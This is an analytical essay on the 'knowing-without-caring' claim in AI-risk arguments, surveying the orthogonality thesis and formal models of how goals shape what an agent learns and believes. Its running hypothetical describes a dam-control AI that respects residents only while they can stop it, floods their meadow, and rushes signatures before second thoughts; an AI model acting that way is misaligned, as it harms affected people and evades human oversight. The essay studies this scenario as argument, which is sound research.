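# Goals that choose what an agent learns and goals that bias what it believes

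## The claim, and two ways goals can affect what an agent believes

Any agent, whether a person, an animal or a computer program, has beliefs about the world and goals it is trying to reach. In practice its goals affect its beliefs as well as its actions, although it is convenient to treat beliefs and goals as separate. A *bounded agent*, meaning one with limited time, memory, attention or computing power, cannot learn everything, so what it looks into depends partly on what it wants. Goals can also pull beliefs away from the evidence, as when people reason towards a conclusion they hoped for, which psychologists call *motivated reasoning*.

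Both effects matter for a common claim in arguments about the dangers of advanced AI: a capable system could hold accurate beliefs about what people value without those beliefs moving it to act. This is the *knowing-without-caring claim*. Caring here means giving what people value some weight as an end, not only as a means.

Suppose a system runs a hydroelectric dam and its only final goal is power output. People nearby value the fishing, a yearly riverbank festival and a meadow just above the waterline. Anglers once persuaded a court to stop the turbines, so the system now times its water releases to keep the fish alive. It knows that people value the fishing and acts on that knowledge, but it does not care about the fishing. If the court lost its power to stop the turbines, the system would let the fish die whenever that produced more electricity.

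### Where the claim comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard academic form, the *orthogonality thesis*, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis is that, in principle, how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goals can be. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He allows for exceptions, since a very simple mind may lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

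Orthogonality is close to the knowing-without-caring claim, but someone could accept one and reject the other. Bostrom considers the objection that enough intelligence might bring certain beliefs with it, and that these beliefs would motivate an agent by themselves. David Hume held that no belief motivates without a desire, which would answer the objection, but Bostrom does not want his thesis to depend on Hume. He also suggests that an agent's standing desires might be strong enough to override any motives such beliefs produce, or that an agent might be arbitrarily intelligent without ever forming the beliefs. This last possibility would preserve orthogonality, but it would not be a case of knowing without caring, because the agent would fail to care only through lacking the knowledge.

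Whether a belief can motivate someone by itself may depend on the kind of belief. The beliefs that matter for the dam are factual, for instance that the residents love the meadow and would fight to keep it. A person might doubt that factual beliefs motivate anyone by themselves and still think that the moral belief "it would be wrong to flood the meadow" does.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on the Alignment Forum's wiki. He imagines aliens who pay a fortune for every paperclip. People could work out how to make a great many without special difficulty. The weak form is that, since a mind can compute how many paperclips a plan would produce, some possible agent simply picks plans by that number. The strong form adds that such an agent needs no twist or blind spot, and can be at least as good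 at making paperclips as someone who does it for the aliens' money.

Yudkowsky also describes what would make the strong form false. Suppose an agent could keep wanting paperclips only because some defect kept it from noticing how pointless they are, and the same defect limited its intelligence. The paid paperclip-maker, which lacks the defect, would then be more intelligent. Evidence that goals reduce an agent's understanding would therefore bear on the strong form, while the weak form could still be true despite a good deal of such evidence.

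Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restate the argument, with tiny titanium cubes in place of paperclips, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book on the danger of superintelligent AI. The machinery that lets one mind work out how to make cubes for pay could, in another mind, directly guide that mind's actions. Such a system could get top marks in a written ethics exam, they write, but its answers would not influence what it did.

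This answers an old objection, that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would be clever enough to understand what its makers meant, so a catastrophe through misunderstanding makes no sense. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith cites a slogan for the reply, "the genie knows but doesn't care". If someone wishes for a genie to fulfil their values and the result is a disaster, the genie may have understood the wish perfectly and given it no weight. People overlook this possibility when they assume the genie must have been stupid, weak or malicious.

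Programmers also have to give a system its goals before it is clever enough to advise them. When it later works out exactly what they wanted, it can use that knowledge to pursue the goals it already has. An instruction such as "become whatever we would have wanted" helps only if the programmers can specify it correctly at the start, despite understanding imperfectly what they want.

### Two readings of "could"

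The "could" in the knowing-without-caring claim has two readings. The *possibility reading* is only that such a system can exist. The *expectation reading* is that capable systems developers build by realistic methods may well turn out this way.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that writers on AI risk have often conflated a weak and a strong version of the orthogonality thesis. It argues that Bostrom's paper, and a later one by Stuart Armstrong, support only the theoretical possibility of unfriendly AI and show almost nothing about its likelihood. It also suggests that many readers believe the much bolder claim that intelligence and motives are nearly independent, so that a friendly AI would be a freak accident. In an informal poll, 14 of 16 people took the thesis to imply little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. This is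 weak evidence, because someone pointed out that "no relationship" might only mean "no strict logical implication", and in a reworded poll 10 of 13 people chose options about theoretical possibility.

The original texts are more carefully qualified on this point than their reputation suggests. Bostrom says in a footnote that his thesis does not imply it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal, or one that respects human beings. Yudkowsky and Soares write that orthogonality leaves open how hard it is to instil any particular goal.

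An example from biology shows how the readings differ. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) observes that a species that strives for its own extinction is possible, but that we shouldn't expect natural selection to produce one. Training an AI system is also a selection process. The paper goes on to argue that the goals training favours are dangerous anyway, a claim that needs a separate argument.

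*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) examines Müller and Cannon's version of the argument that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity. One premise is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. That premise is only about what is possible. To show a risk worth worrying about, the argument also needs some reason to think that people might actually build such an AI.

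Christian Tarsney (2025) spells out the missing step in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, which examines the argument that AI agents will tend to seek power because power helps with most goals. He takes orthogonality to mean that making a system very intelligent does not guarantee that it has any particular final goal, including human welfare. He adds a separate premise, *alignment difficulty*: it is hard to give an artificial agent the intended values, or at least hard to be confident of having done so before deploying it. If most goals favour power-seeking, the two premises together suggest that nobody should be extremely confident, before deployment, that a new agent will not seek power.

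This is a modest form of the expectation reading. When the possible harm is the loss of human control over the future, it is enough that capable systems "may well" know and not care, and the argument does not require that most of them will. Tarsney is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves, because he finds it unclear whether alignment will be hard.

The possibility reading is still useful. In the comments on Richard Ngo's post *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment*, one commenter recalls that thoughtful people used to believe a smarter AI would necessarily be good, since it would figure out what is right. Showing that a smarter AI could possibly be bad is enough to answer that belief. Another participant objects that establishing a possibility is "very far from" establishing a default outcome. The reply compares AI to a loaded die. Someone who thought that only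 one face was bad, and then learns that all but one are, should become more worried, even without knowing how the die is loaded. That seems right for someone who knows almost nothing else, but the argument weakens as people learn how developers train these systems, because training determines how the die is loaded.

Yudkowsky and Soares also assert the expectation reading. In *Wouldn't AI recognize our intrinsic moral worth?*, another page on their book's website, they write that AIs are unlikely to be moved by their moral understanding. One of their comparisons is with students of evolutionary biology, who learn what process shaped them but do not then spend their lives donating to sperm and egg banks.

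Carlsmith thinks the comparison with evolution fails at an important point. Natural selection could not have given humans motives aimed directly at genetic fitness, because until recently no human had the concept. Today's AI systems learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they plausibly have concepts such as honesty and harmlessness early in the process that shapes their final form. He grants that a system can know what these words mean without being motivated by them. But he thinks having the concepts that early makes them more likely to end up structuring the system's motives.

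His point also weakens the argument from timing, which depends on goals forming before understanding. In a language model, the order is closer to the reverse. None of this counts against the possibility reading, and Carlsmith still finds it plausible that such systems will have strange motives.

### The festival and the meadow

Suppose the dam system never learns about the festival. It has never looked at the town's calendar, because the calendar doesn't affect how much electricity a given release of water produces. One summer the system opens the gates on the wrong weekend and floods the riverbank, even though it hasn't misread anything.

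Bostrom's paper already allows for this. He notes that in formal models, the *value of information* is the difference between how well an agent can expect to do if it decides with the information and how well if it decides without it. Information that will never change a decision has no value, and if learning it takes time or memory, the agent is better off not learning it. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its own brain.

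The dam system has *goal-selective knowledge*, or true beliefs whose subjects depend on its goals. It is right about river flow, turbine wear and anglers who have lawyers, but its knowledge falls short in *coverage*, which is how much of a subject an agent has beliefs about.

Yudkowsky discusses the related worry that a paperclip-maker would have no curiosity about electromagnetism and would fall behind more curious agents. He answers that if an onlooker can see that physics would help to make paperclips, a competent agent can see it too. This works for useful knowledge, so the system would learn about the festival if flooding it were likely to bring another court order. But an agent has no such reason to learn things that are useless for its goal. A bounded agent may also have to spend effort to find out whether a topic is useful.

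Raising the water level by two metres would increase output and flood the meadow. The system has a petition against the plan, the minutes of several angry meetings and a record of residents blockading the access road the last time. Suppose a disinterested reader of the same file would put the chance of resistance at 90 per cent, but the system puts it at 20 per cent because the plan that yields the most power is feasible only if the residents accept it. This is a *goal-distorted belief*, one that is less accurate than the agent's evidence allows because the agent's goals favour it. *Accuracy* is how close the beliefs an agent has are to the truth.

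The word "because" in that definition excludes errors that the goal didn't cause. If an identical system with the same file, but with healthy fish stocks as its goal, also arrived at 20 per cent, the error would have some other source, perhaps a badly designed forecasting method. The definition also excludes a system that tells the water board the residents will accept the plan while it quietly prepares for a blockade, because that system's *assertion* (what it says) is false but its belief is sound.

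The two failures also need different remedies. A calendar can fix the ignorance about the festival, but a second petition may not correct the belief about the meadow, because the system discounted the first one.

They also differ in how they affect output. The system may generate just as much electricity without knowing about the festival, whereas a blockade it failed to foresee could stop the turbines for weeks. A designer who cared only about output would want to remove the distortion and might leave the ignorance alone. Not every case is so easy to classify, and some philosophers doubt that beliefs and goals can be separated clearly enough for the distinction to hold.

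### What it would take to undermine the claim

A critic of the knowing-without-caring claim has to show either that the system fails to know or that knowing brings caring with it. To refute the possibility reading, the critic must rule out every system that knows and does not care, because a single one would establish that reading. The critic can refute the expectation reading by showing that realistic training rarely produces such systems.

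The dam system that has never heard of the festival is still an example of knowing about the fishing without caring about it, though it is not such an example for the festival. Gaps like this would undermine the claim as a whole only if they covered most of what people value, including the things a system has practical reasons to track because people can obstruct it. Distortion would similarly have to spread well beyond the few beliefs that happen to be convenient. Even if a critic showed this, the residents would be no safer, because the meadow is flooded whether the system doesn't know what they value or knows and doesn't care.

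The other route is to argue that knowledge itself motivates. Yudkowsky uses the name *universalist moral internalism* for the view that what is right must motivate anyone who understands it, and he concedes that orthogonality contradicts this view. He knows of nobody well versed in the arguments who still defends it, though this is his impression of his own circle, not a survey. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* raises a more psychological version, in which a mind without some genuine sense of social responsibility may find it much harder, or even impossible, to model social behaviour. The added difficulty would weaken the expectation reading, and impossibility would also weaken the possibility reading.

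The claim concerns accurate belief. In Yudkowsky's example, an agent predicts with extreme accuracy what people will say and think about human values, but those values don't move it. Someone who insists that this agent therefore does not "truly understand" them is trying to win the argument by definition. If the dam system can predict which residents will block the road, what compensation they will refuse and what they will say about the meadow at the hearing, it has the knowledge in question. A critic who denies this should be able to name a prediction it would get wrong.

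## Formal models in which goals decide what is learned

The dam system is most likely to mispredict the residents on subjects it had no reason to learn about. Decision theorists, economists and machine-learning researchers have built models in which an agent's goals determine what it learns and how precisely. In these models, one number measures how much a fact matters to the goal, and another measures the resources needed to learn it. With both numbers, one can work out when an agent that cares only about electricity would still learn what the residents value.

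### When learning is free

Suppose the system estimates a 10 per cent chance that one of the dam's turbines has a cracked blade. Full power yields 100 units of electricity if the blade is sound, but if it is cracked, the turbine breaks and the system loses 400. Half power yields 60 either way. Without more information, full power has an expected yield of 50 (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400), so the system should run at half power. Inspecting the blade first would let it use full power if the blade is sound and half power if it is cracked, for an expected yield of 96 (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 60). The value of information is the difference between 96 and 60, or 36 units, so the inspection is worthwhile if it reduces the yield by less than 36 units.

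The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this value is never negative for an agent that maximises its expected payoff and gets the information free. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds an early version of the argument in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, and Frank Ramsey had sketched another in an unpublished note. The proof starts with the act that looks best before the inspection. Its expected payoff after the inspection, averaged over the possible results, equals its expected payoff before. The agent can still choose that act whatever the result, so it cannot expect to do worse by inspecting, and it expects to do better if some result would make it switch.

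The dam system has no use for the date of the riverbank festival, but it would lose nothing by learning the date if learning took no resources. Goals start to affect which facts an agent learns once learning takes resources.

According to *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), Good's result also requires that the agent's choices not change the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about, that it later act as it now plans to, and that its starting probabilities be well behaved. The first condition often fails in games, where other people respond to what an agent does. If the residents discover that the system has been studying their legal funds, they may start raising money, and the system might have done better not to look. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false". The first condition is especially likely to fail when the agent is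 learning about people, who, unlike a river, can react to being studied.

### A price on attention

The economist Christopher Sims proposed a general way to model limits on learning. *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003) assumes that an agent's observations can affect its actions only through a channel of limited capacity. The theory that grew out of this, *rational inattention*, applies even when every fact is freely available, because the agent still has to process the facts.

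In *Rational Inattention*, a review of the field, Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021) describe a manager who has to set a price without knowing the state of the market. She first decides what to find out, then sets the price based on what she learns. If she pays more attention to periods of low demand, her prices will be more precise in those periods and less precise in others. Her goals therefore influence which mistakes she makes, though she will make some in any case.

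In the standard version, the agent maximises its expected payoff minus λ times the amount of information it processes. This amount is the *mutual information* between the state of the world and the agent's action, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is often measured in nats, and learning how a fair coin landed takes about 0.69 nats. The number λ is how much is subtracted from the expected payoff for each nat.

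Suppose the dam system is uncertain about two independent quantities, the river's flow next month and the strength of the residents' wishes about the meadow. Each has a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with variance 1, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The penalty for an error about either quantity is w times the squared error, where w is that quantity's weight in the system's goal. *Mechanics of linear quadratic Gaussian rational inattention tracking problems* (Fulton, 2017) gives the information acquired about a Gaussian quantity as half the logarithm of the ratio of the old variance to the new.

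If the system reduces the variance of its error from 1 to v, its total loss is therefore wv from the remaining errors plus (λ/2) ln(1/v) from acquiring the information. Lowering v a little further reduces the first term by w per unit of variance and increases the second by λ/(2v). The system should keep learning until these two rates are equal, at v = λ/(2w). If λ/(2w) is greater than 1, even the first reduction in variance would increase the total loss, so the system learns nothing.

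| What the system could learn | w | λ | Error variance left | Information acquired, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River flow | 4 | 1 | 0.125 | 1.04 |
| Residents' wishes, when residents have little power | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Residents' wishes, when residents can block the dam | 4 | 1 | 0.125 | 1.04 |
| Residents' wishes, little power but cheaper information | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.80 |

In the second row, the residents' wishes matter a sixteenth as much as the river's flow, but the system learns nothing about them, rather than a sixteenth as much, because learning about a fact is not worthwhile when its w is below λ/2. Reducing λ, the penalty on acquiring information, lowers that threshold but does not remove it. At λ = 0.1 the system would still ignore a fact with w = 0.04, and it would ignore a fact with w = 0 at any positive λ.

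The weight w measures how much an error matters to the agent, whatever the reason. One system might have w = 4 because it wants the residents to be happy and another because it fears a blockade, and both would learn the residents' wishes to the same precision. As λ falls towards zero, the second system's error also falls towards zero, although that system never comes to care about the residents. This fits the possibility reading well, at least for wishes that people can act on.

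Rational inattention requires an agent's beliefs after learning to be consistent with its beliefs before. The system in the second row, which learns nothing about the meadow, therefore stays as uncertain as it was and does not come to believe that the residents are indifferent. In this theory, an agent's goals affect what it learns but are assumed not to distort what it believes, so the theory cannot be evidence about how often distortion happens.

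Assuming that the two quantities are independent simplifies the arithmetic, but the assumption is doubtful for real human values. What people want affects prices, court records, road traffic and when they use electricity. A system that studies electricity demand to plan its releases will therefore learn something about evening meals and religious holidays, even if it isn't trying to.

*Deciding What to Learn* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2021) applies a similar trade-off to an agent that learns by trial and error, observing what happens and receiving a reward after each action. Such agents usually try to find the best action, which can take far too long when there are thousands of actions. Thompson sampling, a standard method, draws a possible world at random from the agent's current beliefs and takes the action that would be best in that world. With a very large number of actions, an agent using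 this method may keep trying new ones and never settle on one.

Arumugam and Van Roy's agent chooses a less ambitious target. In every period it looks for the target action that minimises

information needed to identify the target + β × expected squared shortfall in reward,

where the shortfall is the difference in average reward between the best action and the target. The designer chooses β. At β = 0 any action will do and the agent has nothing to learn, while for very large β the target is the best action itself. Because the agent recalculates the target as its beliefs change, nobody has to decide in advance what is good enough in each situation. In some of their experiments the agent was even better than Thompson sampling at finding the best action.

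If the dam system worked like this and had hundreds of possible release schedules, dozens of them nearly as good as the best, it would learn just enough to find one of these. It would not go through a list of facts and weigh each one. Each of the near-best schedules might spoil a different group's afternoon by the river, but the system would not need to find out which group would be affected.

### Models that are right for a purpose

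An agent that plans several steps ahead needs a *world model*, the part that predicts what will happen. Designers often train this model to predict every observable change as accurately as possible. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that an agent with limited capacity does better with a model built for the calculations it will perform.

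In this setting the world has a set of states, and the agent's model gives the reward for each action in each state and the probability of each next state. A *policy* π is a rule for choosing actions. A *value function* v assigns each state a number for how good it is to be in. To evaluate a policy, the agent repeats one calculation for every state s. It adds the expected immediate reward to the expected value of the next state, discounted by a factor γ because it comes later. The result is E[r(s, A) + γv(S′)], where A is the action the policy chooses and S′ is the next state. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of value functions if this calculation gives the same result under both models for every policy and value function in those sets and in every state.

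Suppose a weekend release of water leads either to a low reservoir and a dry festival or to a low reservoir and a flooded one. If the dam system's value functions give these two states the same number, a model that swaps their probabilities is value equivalent to the true one. The system could be confidently wrong about the festival and plan its output perfectly. In the rational inattention model it would merely have been unsure. But this is still not goal-distorted belief, because the goal of producing electricity does not favour either error. (Some theorists make a similar claim about perception, that evolution tuned it to payoffs and not to truth.)

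Grimm and colleagues work out how much freedom is left as the agent uses its model for more purposes. Let |S| be the number of states and |A| the number of actions. Take m policies and k value functions that are independent of each other in the sense of linear algebra, meaning roughly that none is just a weighted mixture of the rest. If the rewards are known, the set of transition models that still fit has dimension at most

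|S|(|S||A| − mk).

The dimension is the number of independent ways to adjust the model's probabilities without changing any of the calculations. With 10 states, 4 actions and 4 policies, the bound is 360 for one value function, 200 for five and 0 for ten, where only the true model fits.

The figure of 360 is less informative than it looks, because it is also the dimension with no restriction. There are 40 pairs of a state and an action, each with ten probabilities that must add up to 1, so nine are free in each pair and 360 in total. The bound ignores the requirement that they add up to 1. Once that is included, a single value function that differs between at least two states reduces the dimension to 320 or less. An agent with sufficiently varied goals still has to have a true model.

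A new value function adds no useful variety if it is a weighted sum of ones the agent already uses, because it rules out no further models. Even a thousand value functions would let the agent confuse the flooded festival with the dry one if they all treated the two alike. At least one of the agent's purposes has to depend on the difference. A blockade after the flood would be enough, since a blocked dam produces less electricity.

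A bounded agent may also be unable to represent the true model. Grimm and colleagues show that, in that case, no model it can represent is equivalent to the true one for all policies and all value functions, so it has to get something wrong. They also show that if the agent chooses the model that best fits the data overall, it can miss another model it can represent that would have been exactly right for its purposes.

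### What MuZero's model gets wrong

MuZero, DeepMind's program for playing Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games, has a world model of this purposive kind. The model learns to predict future rewards, values and MuZero's own choices of action, but it is not trained to predict what the board or screen will look like. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested how well such a model does what it is trained to do.

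They trained 30 copies of MuZero on Cart Pole, in which the player keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart, 30 on a version of Lunar Lander and 20 on Atari Breakout. They then used the learned models to predict the total reward from sequences of actions, and compared the predictions with the rewards in the real game. Predictions for one or two steps were almost exactly right. The errors grew as the sequences lengthened to ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout, even when the actions were ones MuZero would choose.

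He and colleagues ranked every possible short sequence of actions by its probability under MuZero's own policy and found that the less probable the sequence, the worse the program's prediction. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were also poor at evaluating the better policies that the same copy of MuZero learned later.

MuZero normally uses a learned estimate of which actions are promising to guide its search. When He and colleagues removed that guidance, so that the search treated all actions equally, planning with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked somewhat, but much less well than planning with the real rules of the game. The guidance had been keeping the search in states where the model was accurate.

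These errors matter for MuZero's goal because they are errors in predicted reward. But the goal can't be blamed for all of them, because MuZero learns from its own play and had little data about actions it rarely took. A model trained to predict every pixel from the same data might have made the same mistakes, and He and colleagues leave that comparison to future work. The goal was at least an indirect cause, because it determined which actions the program practised.

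If a dam system learned in this way, the risk would come from new plans. It might accurately predict how residents respond to its weekly releases but make poor predictions about how they would respond to losing the meadow, which it has never tried to flood.

### Agents with many goals

Each of MuZero's copies learned one game, but Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, ask what an agent must have learned if it can reach a wide range of goals. They assume that the agent can fully observe the state of its world, and that the world has finitely many states, all reachable from one another, with fixed transition probabilities. A goal is a series of sub-goals to reach in order, or a choice between several such series, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest series. The agent has failure rate δ up to depth n if, for every goal of depth n or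 less, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance.

Their theorem is that the agent's choices alone then determine a model of the world. If the true probability of some transition is P, the model's error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose someone gives the dam system a goal it can reach in two ways. Both require opening a gate fifty times, but one requires that protests follow at most k of the openings, and the other that they follow more than k. The system's first move commits it to one of these. When k is small, a competent system will bet on "more than k", and when k is large, on "at most k". The value of k at which it switches shows roughly how likely a protest is to follow an opening.

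For a transition with probability one half, a perfectly competent agent with goals of depth 51 has an error of at most 0.1. If the agent's chance of success may be as low as half the best achievable, the limit rises only to 0.14. Lowering the limit to 0.01 for a perfectly competent agent requires goals of depth 5,001. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals concern only the next state need not have learned anything about the transition probabilities, because one can construct such an agent that is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

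The researchers also ran an experiment in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The researchers could still recover the world's probabilities from the agents' choices with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

The theorem assumes a highly competent agent, and several papers have tried to weaken that assumption. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot see everything. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, shows that good average performance is enough, without a guarantee for every goal. But he points out that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must draw a distinction its goals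 never test.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, go further and argue that no realistic agent is general in the original sense. They prove that if an agent acts only on the current state and is even slightly suboptimal, then for any chosen failure rate, there is a sufficiently deep goal on which the agent fails more often than that. So they test one transition at a time. If an agent does well on goals that depend on a particular transition, its model of that transition must be accurate, whatever it believes about the rest of the world. With goals of depth 50, a failure rate of 5 per cent and a true probability of one half, their bound on the error is about 0.025, compared with about 0.10 for the bound of Richens and colleagues. Lu and colleagues add that agents in complex environments often succeed with a completely wrong model of whatever is irrelevant to their tasks.

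An agent with one goal reveals much less. According to *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026), the best policy for a single goal carries n log m bits of information about the world, where n is now the number of states and m the number of actions. With 10 states and 4 actions, that is 20 bits, far too few to determine 360 free probabilities.

Whether the dam system must know about the residents therefore depends on whether it is a specialist. A system that only maximises output can have large gaps in its knowledge of them. A general-purpose system that can reliably carry out instructions such as "get the residents to agree", "find out who would object" or "keep the festival dry" needs an accurate model of how these people respond. Most writers on the subject worry about general systems, which supports the knowledge half of the expectation reading.

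Richens and colleagues qualify their result in two ways. Their theorem shows that the agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan or knows its contents in any richer sense. The limit on the error can also be large compared with a small probability. If a certain release provokes a riot once in a thousand times, an agent with goals of depth 51 could be wrong by 0.006, six times the true probability, so an agent can be very competent overall and not know that riots happen.

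### Facts the agent has not noticed

All of these models assume that someone has already listed the possible states of the world. The dam system's list includes how strongly the residents hold their wishes, so the system can decide whether to find out more. In practice, an agent is often ignorant of something that isn't on its list. Nobody has told the dam system that there is a festival, for example, so its list has no entry for the festival and the system can't assign it a weight.

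Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a case like this in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, a page on their book's website. A person sees an odd patch of soil, digs for no particular reason and finds treasure. A machine that calculated the value of information would seemingly never have dug. They reply that human instincts about what deserves a closer look come from what proved useful in the past. Another kind of mind could study those past cases, form the general category of information that turns out to be useful for reasons nobody foresaw, and set aside effort to look for it. It might always investigate a strange squawking noise but check discoloured soil only when that takes little effort.

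Suppose the dam system has read 200 miscellaneous local documents, using resources worth 0.3 units on each, and one of them turned out to be worth 100 units. The average gain is 0.5 units per document. The system can use this average to estimate the value of the next document without knowing what is in it, and because the estimate exceeds 0.3 units, it should keep reading.

This answers the crude objection that an agent without human curiosity would miss everything that isn't obviously useful. But it depends on a track record, which can mislead. If each document had a one-in-200 chance of containing something valuable, a system that reviewed its habits after 100 documents would have a 61 per cent chance of having found nothing, and it might reasonably stop. Maćkowiak and colleagues say that rational inattention explains why firms and governments prepare too little for rare events such as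 financial crises and pandemics. A track record also covers only the past, so when the system is about to do something new, what it most needs to notice may be of a kind that has never mattered before.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* describes two principles, due to Steele and Stefánsson, for agents that expect to become aware of new possibilities. An agent's present degree of belief should equal the average of those it expects to hold once its awareness has grown, and it should not expect its ranking of the options to change. These principles stop an agent from planning to contradict itself, but they don't help it decide where to look for new possibilities.

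How serious the problem is depends on how much effort it takes to search for information. No person could read every local newspaper, but for a system that can read them all overnight, one useful document in many thousands might justify the search. People also bring some things to an agent's attention, as when residents who are about to lose a meadow write petitions. A capable system would probably soon learn about anything that people often fight over. It could more easily miss things that people have not yet had any reason to mention, and things that matter to those who cannot protest.

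A track record also counts only the discoveries that affected the agent's goal. If the system reads town calendars for a year, learns about the festival, a choir and three weddings, and finds that none of them affected output, then it should stop reading calendars, given its goal.

### Reactions and considered wishes

People can block a dam, staff it, insure it, vote on its licence and buy its electricity. An agent therefore has instrumental reasons to learn what people value, and these can make w large even if the agent does not care about anyone. It is less clear that they are reasons to learn those values in full. The worked example treated the residents' wishes as a single number, but how residents will react to a plan is a different question from what they would want if they had the facts and time to reflect.

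Fulton repeats an example from Sims in which an agent needs to know only the sum of several quantities. The agent processes information so that its remaining errors about the quantities tend to cancel, which gives it a good estimate of the total and poorer estimates of the parts. A dam system that has to predict the size of a blockade needs a total of this sort. It could forecast a crowd of about eighty without knowing which households would send someone or why people would come.

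People's wishes are also hidden, and an agent has to infer them from what people say and do. Nayebi notes that when an agent sees only part of the state, different hidden processes can produce the same observable behaviour on every goal up to a given depth. For example, residents who accept compensation for the meadow may not mind losing it very much, or they may mind terribly and think it hopeless to resist. A system whose only goal is to get their signatures has no reason to distinguish these cases until it also considers flooding the cemetery, when residents who gave up the meadow in despair might fight back.

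More varied and longer-term plans therefore push the agent towards a deeper understanding. With enough such plans, the easiest way to predict the residents' behaviour may be to model what they care about and why, just as it is easier to learn the rules of chess than to memorise games. This is plausible, but it does not follow from the models above, because they take the list of states as given and do not compare the resources needed to represent people in different ways.

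A system that plans years ahead should treat residents' later reflection as another reaction to predict, because those who sign in March and regret it by October may sue. But it may be easier for the system to get the papers signed and the meadow flooded before anyone has second thoughts. It would then need to predict that second thoughts would be dangerous, but little about what they would be.

The gap is greatest for reflection that will never take place or will never affect anything the agent wants. One example is what the residents would say about the meadow after a year of well-informed thought, when nobody is going to give them the year. An agent that gives their considered wishes weight as an end has a reason to avoid error here even if the residents are powerless. With w = 4 and λ = 1, it would reduce the error to 0.125. For an agent that wants only electricity, w is zero and the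 error stays at 1 however easy information becomes to acquire, unless the agent learns the answer as a by-product of something else. A critic of the knowing-without-caring claim could point to this sort of prediction.

Growing capability does not necessarily close the gap, because a more capable system may need fewer resources to process information but also depend less on the people around it. At λ = 1 and w = 4, the dam system has an error of 0.125 about the residents' wishes. If processing information takes a tenth of the resources and the residents lose most of their power to obstruct, so that λ = 0.1 and w = 0.25, the error is 0.2. The stronger system would have reason to learn a little less about the residents than the weaker one did, although it might keep what it had learned while it still needed them.

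None of this contradicts the possibility reading, since someone could always reward an indifferent agent for correct answers about what people would want on reflection. The expectation reading depends on what developers actually reward and what a system learns for other reasons. A language model learns about people from text before it has any goals, so its knowledge need not follow the weights in these formal models. When developers then reward good answers to moral questions, they directly increase the penalty for errors about human values. But the people or programs that grade those answers have their own leanings and blind spots, and a system trained on the grades has reason to learn what the graders will approve of, and approval is also a reaction.

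## Formal models in which goals bias what is believed

The models in the previous section explain how the dam system could remain ignorant of the festival, but not how it could read the residents' petition and still expect them to give up the meadow. An agent that uses its beliefs only to choose actions gains nothing from a false one. Overestimating the residents' willingness does not make them more willing, and it may lead the agent to start a plan it should have dropped. A model of goal-distorted belief must therefore either let the agent benefit from the belief itself or assume that beliefs respond to something besides evidence. Economists have tried both, and AI researchers have arrived at much the same mathematics while trying to build better planners.

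### The pleasure of looking forward

Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, start from the fact that people enjoy expecting good things. An investor who overestimates her returns is happier until the results arrive, but she makes worse investments. In their model, an agent has whatever beliefs maximise its average happiness over its life, counting both what it looks forward to and what actually happens. It then acts as well as it can given those beliefs, unaware that they are biased. It can't expect something impossible, so a person without a lottery ticket can't expect to win.

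A small optimistic bias increases the pleasure of anticipation roughly in proportion to its size, but the loss from worse decisions grows only with the square of the bias. This is because payoffs are nearly flat around the best decision, so small errors lose very little.

Suppose the dam system enjoyed expecting the residents to accept the flooding, and this pleasure was worth 0.4 units times the probability it assigned to acceptance. An error of size e in that probability would lose it e² units through worse decisions. If the evidence supports a probability of 0.3, believing 0.31 adds 0.004 units of pleasure and loses 0.0001 units. Raising the belief further is worthwhile until it reaches 0.5, beyond which any increase loses more than it adds. Without the pleasure, errors only lead to losses, so the best belief is 0.3. Brunnermeier and Parker show that, in their model generally, accurate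 beliefs are best if expectations and memories give the agent no happiness.

The same goal can also lead to opposite errors. In one of their examples, identical people who all want to be rich trade a risky asset that has a 75 per cent chance of doing well. In equilibrium, 78 per cent of them overestimate that chance at 82 per cent and buy the asset, while the other 22 per cent underestimate it at 38 per cent and bet against it. Both groups expect to win.

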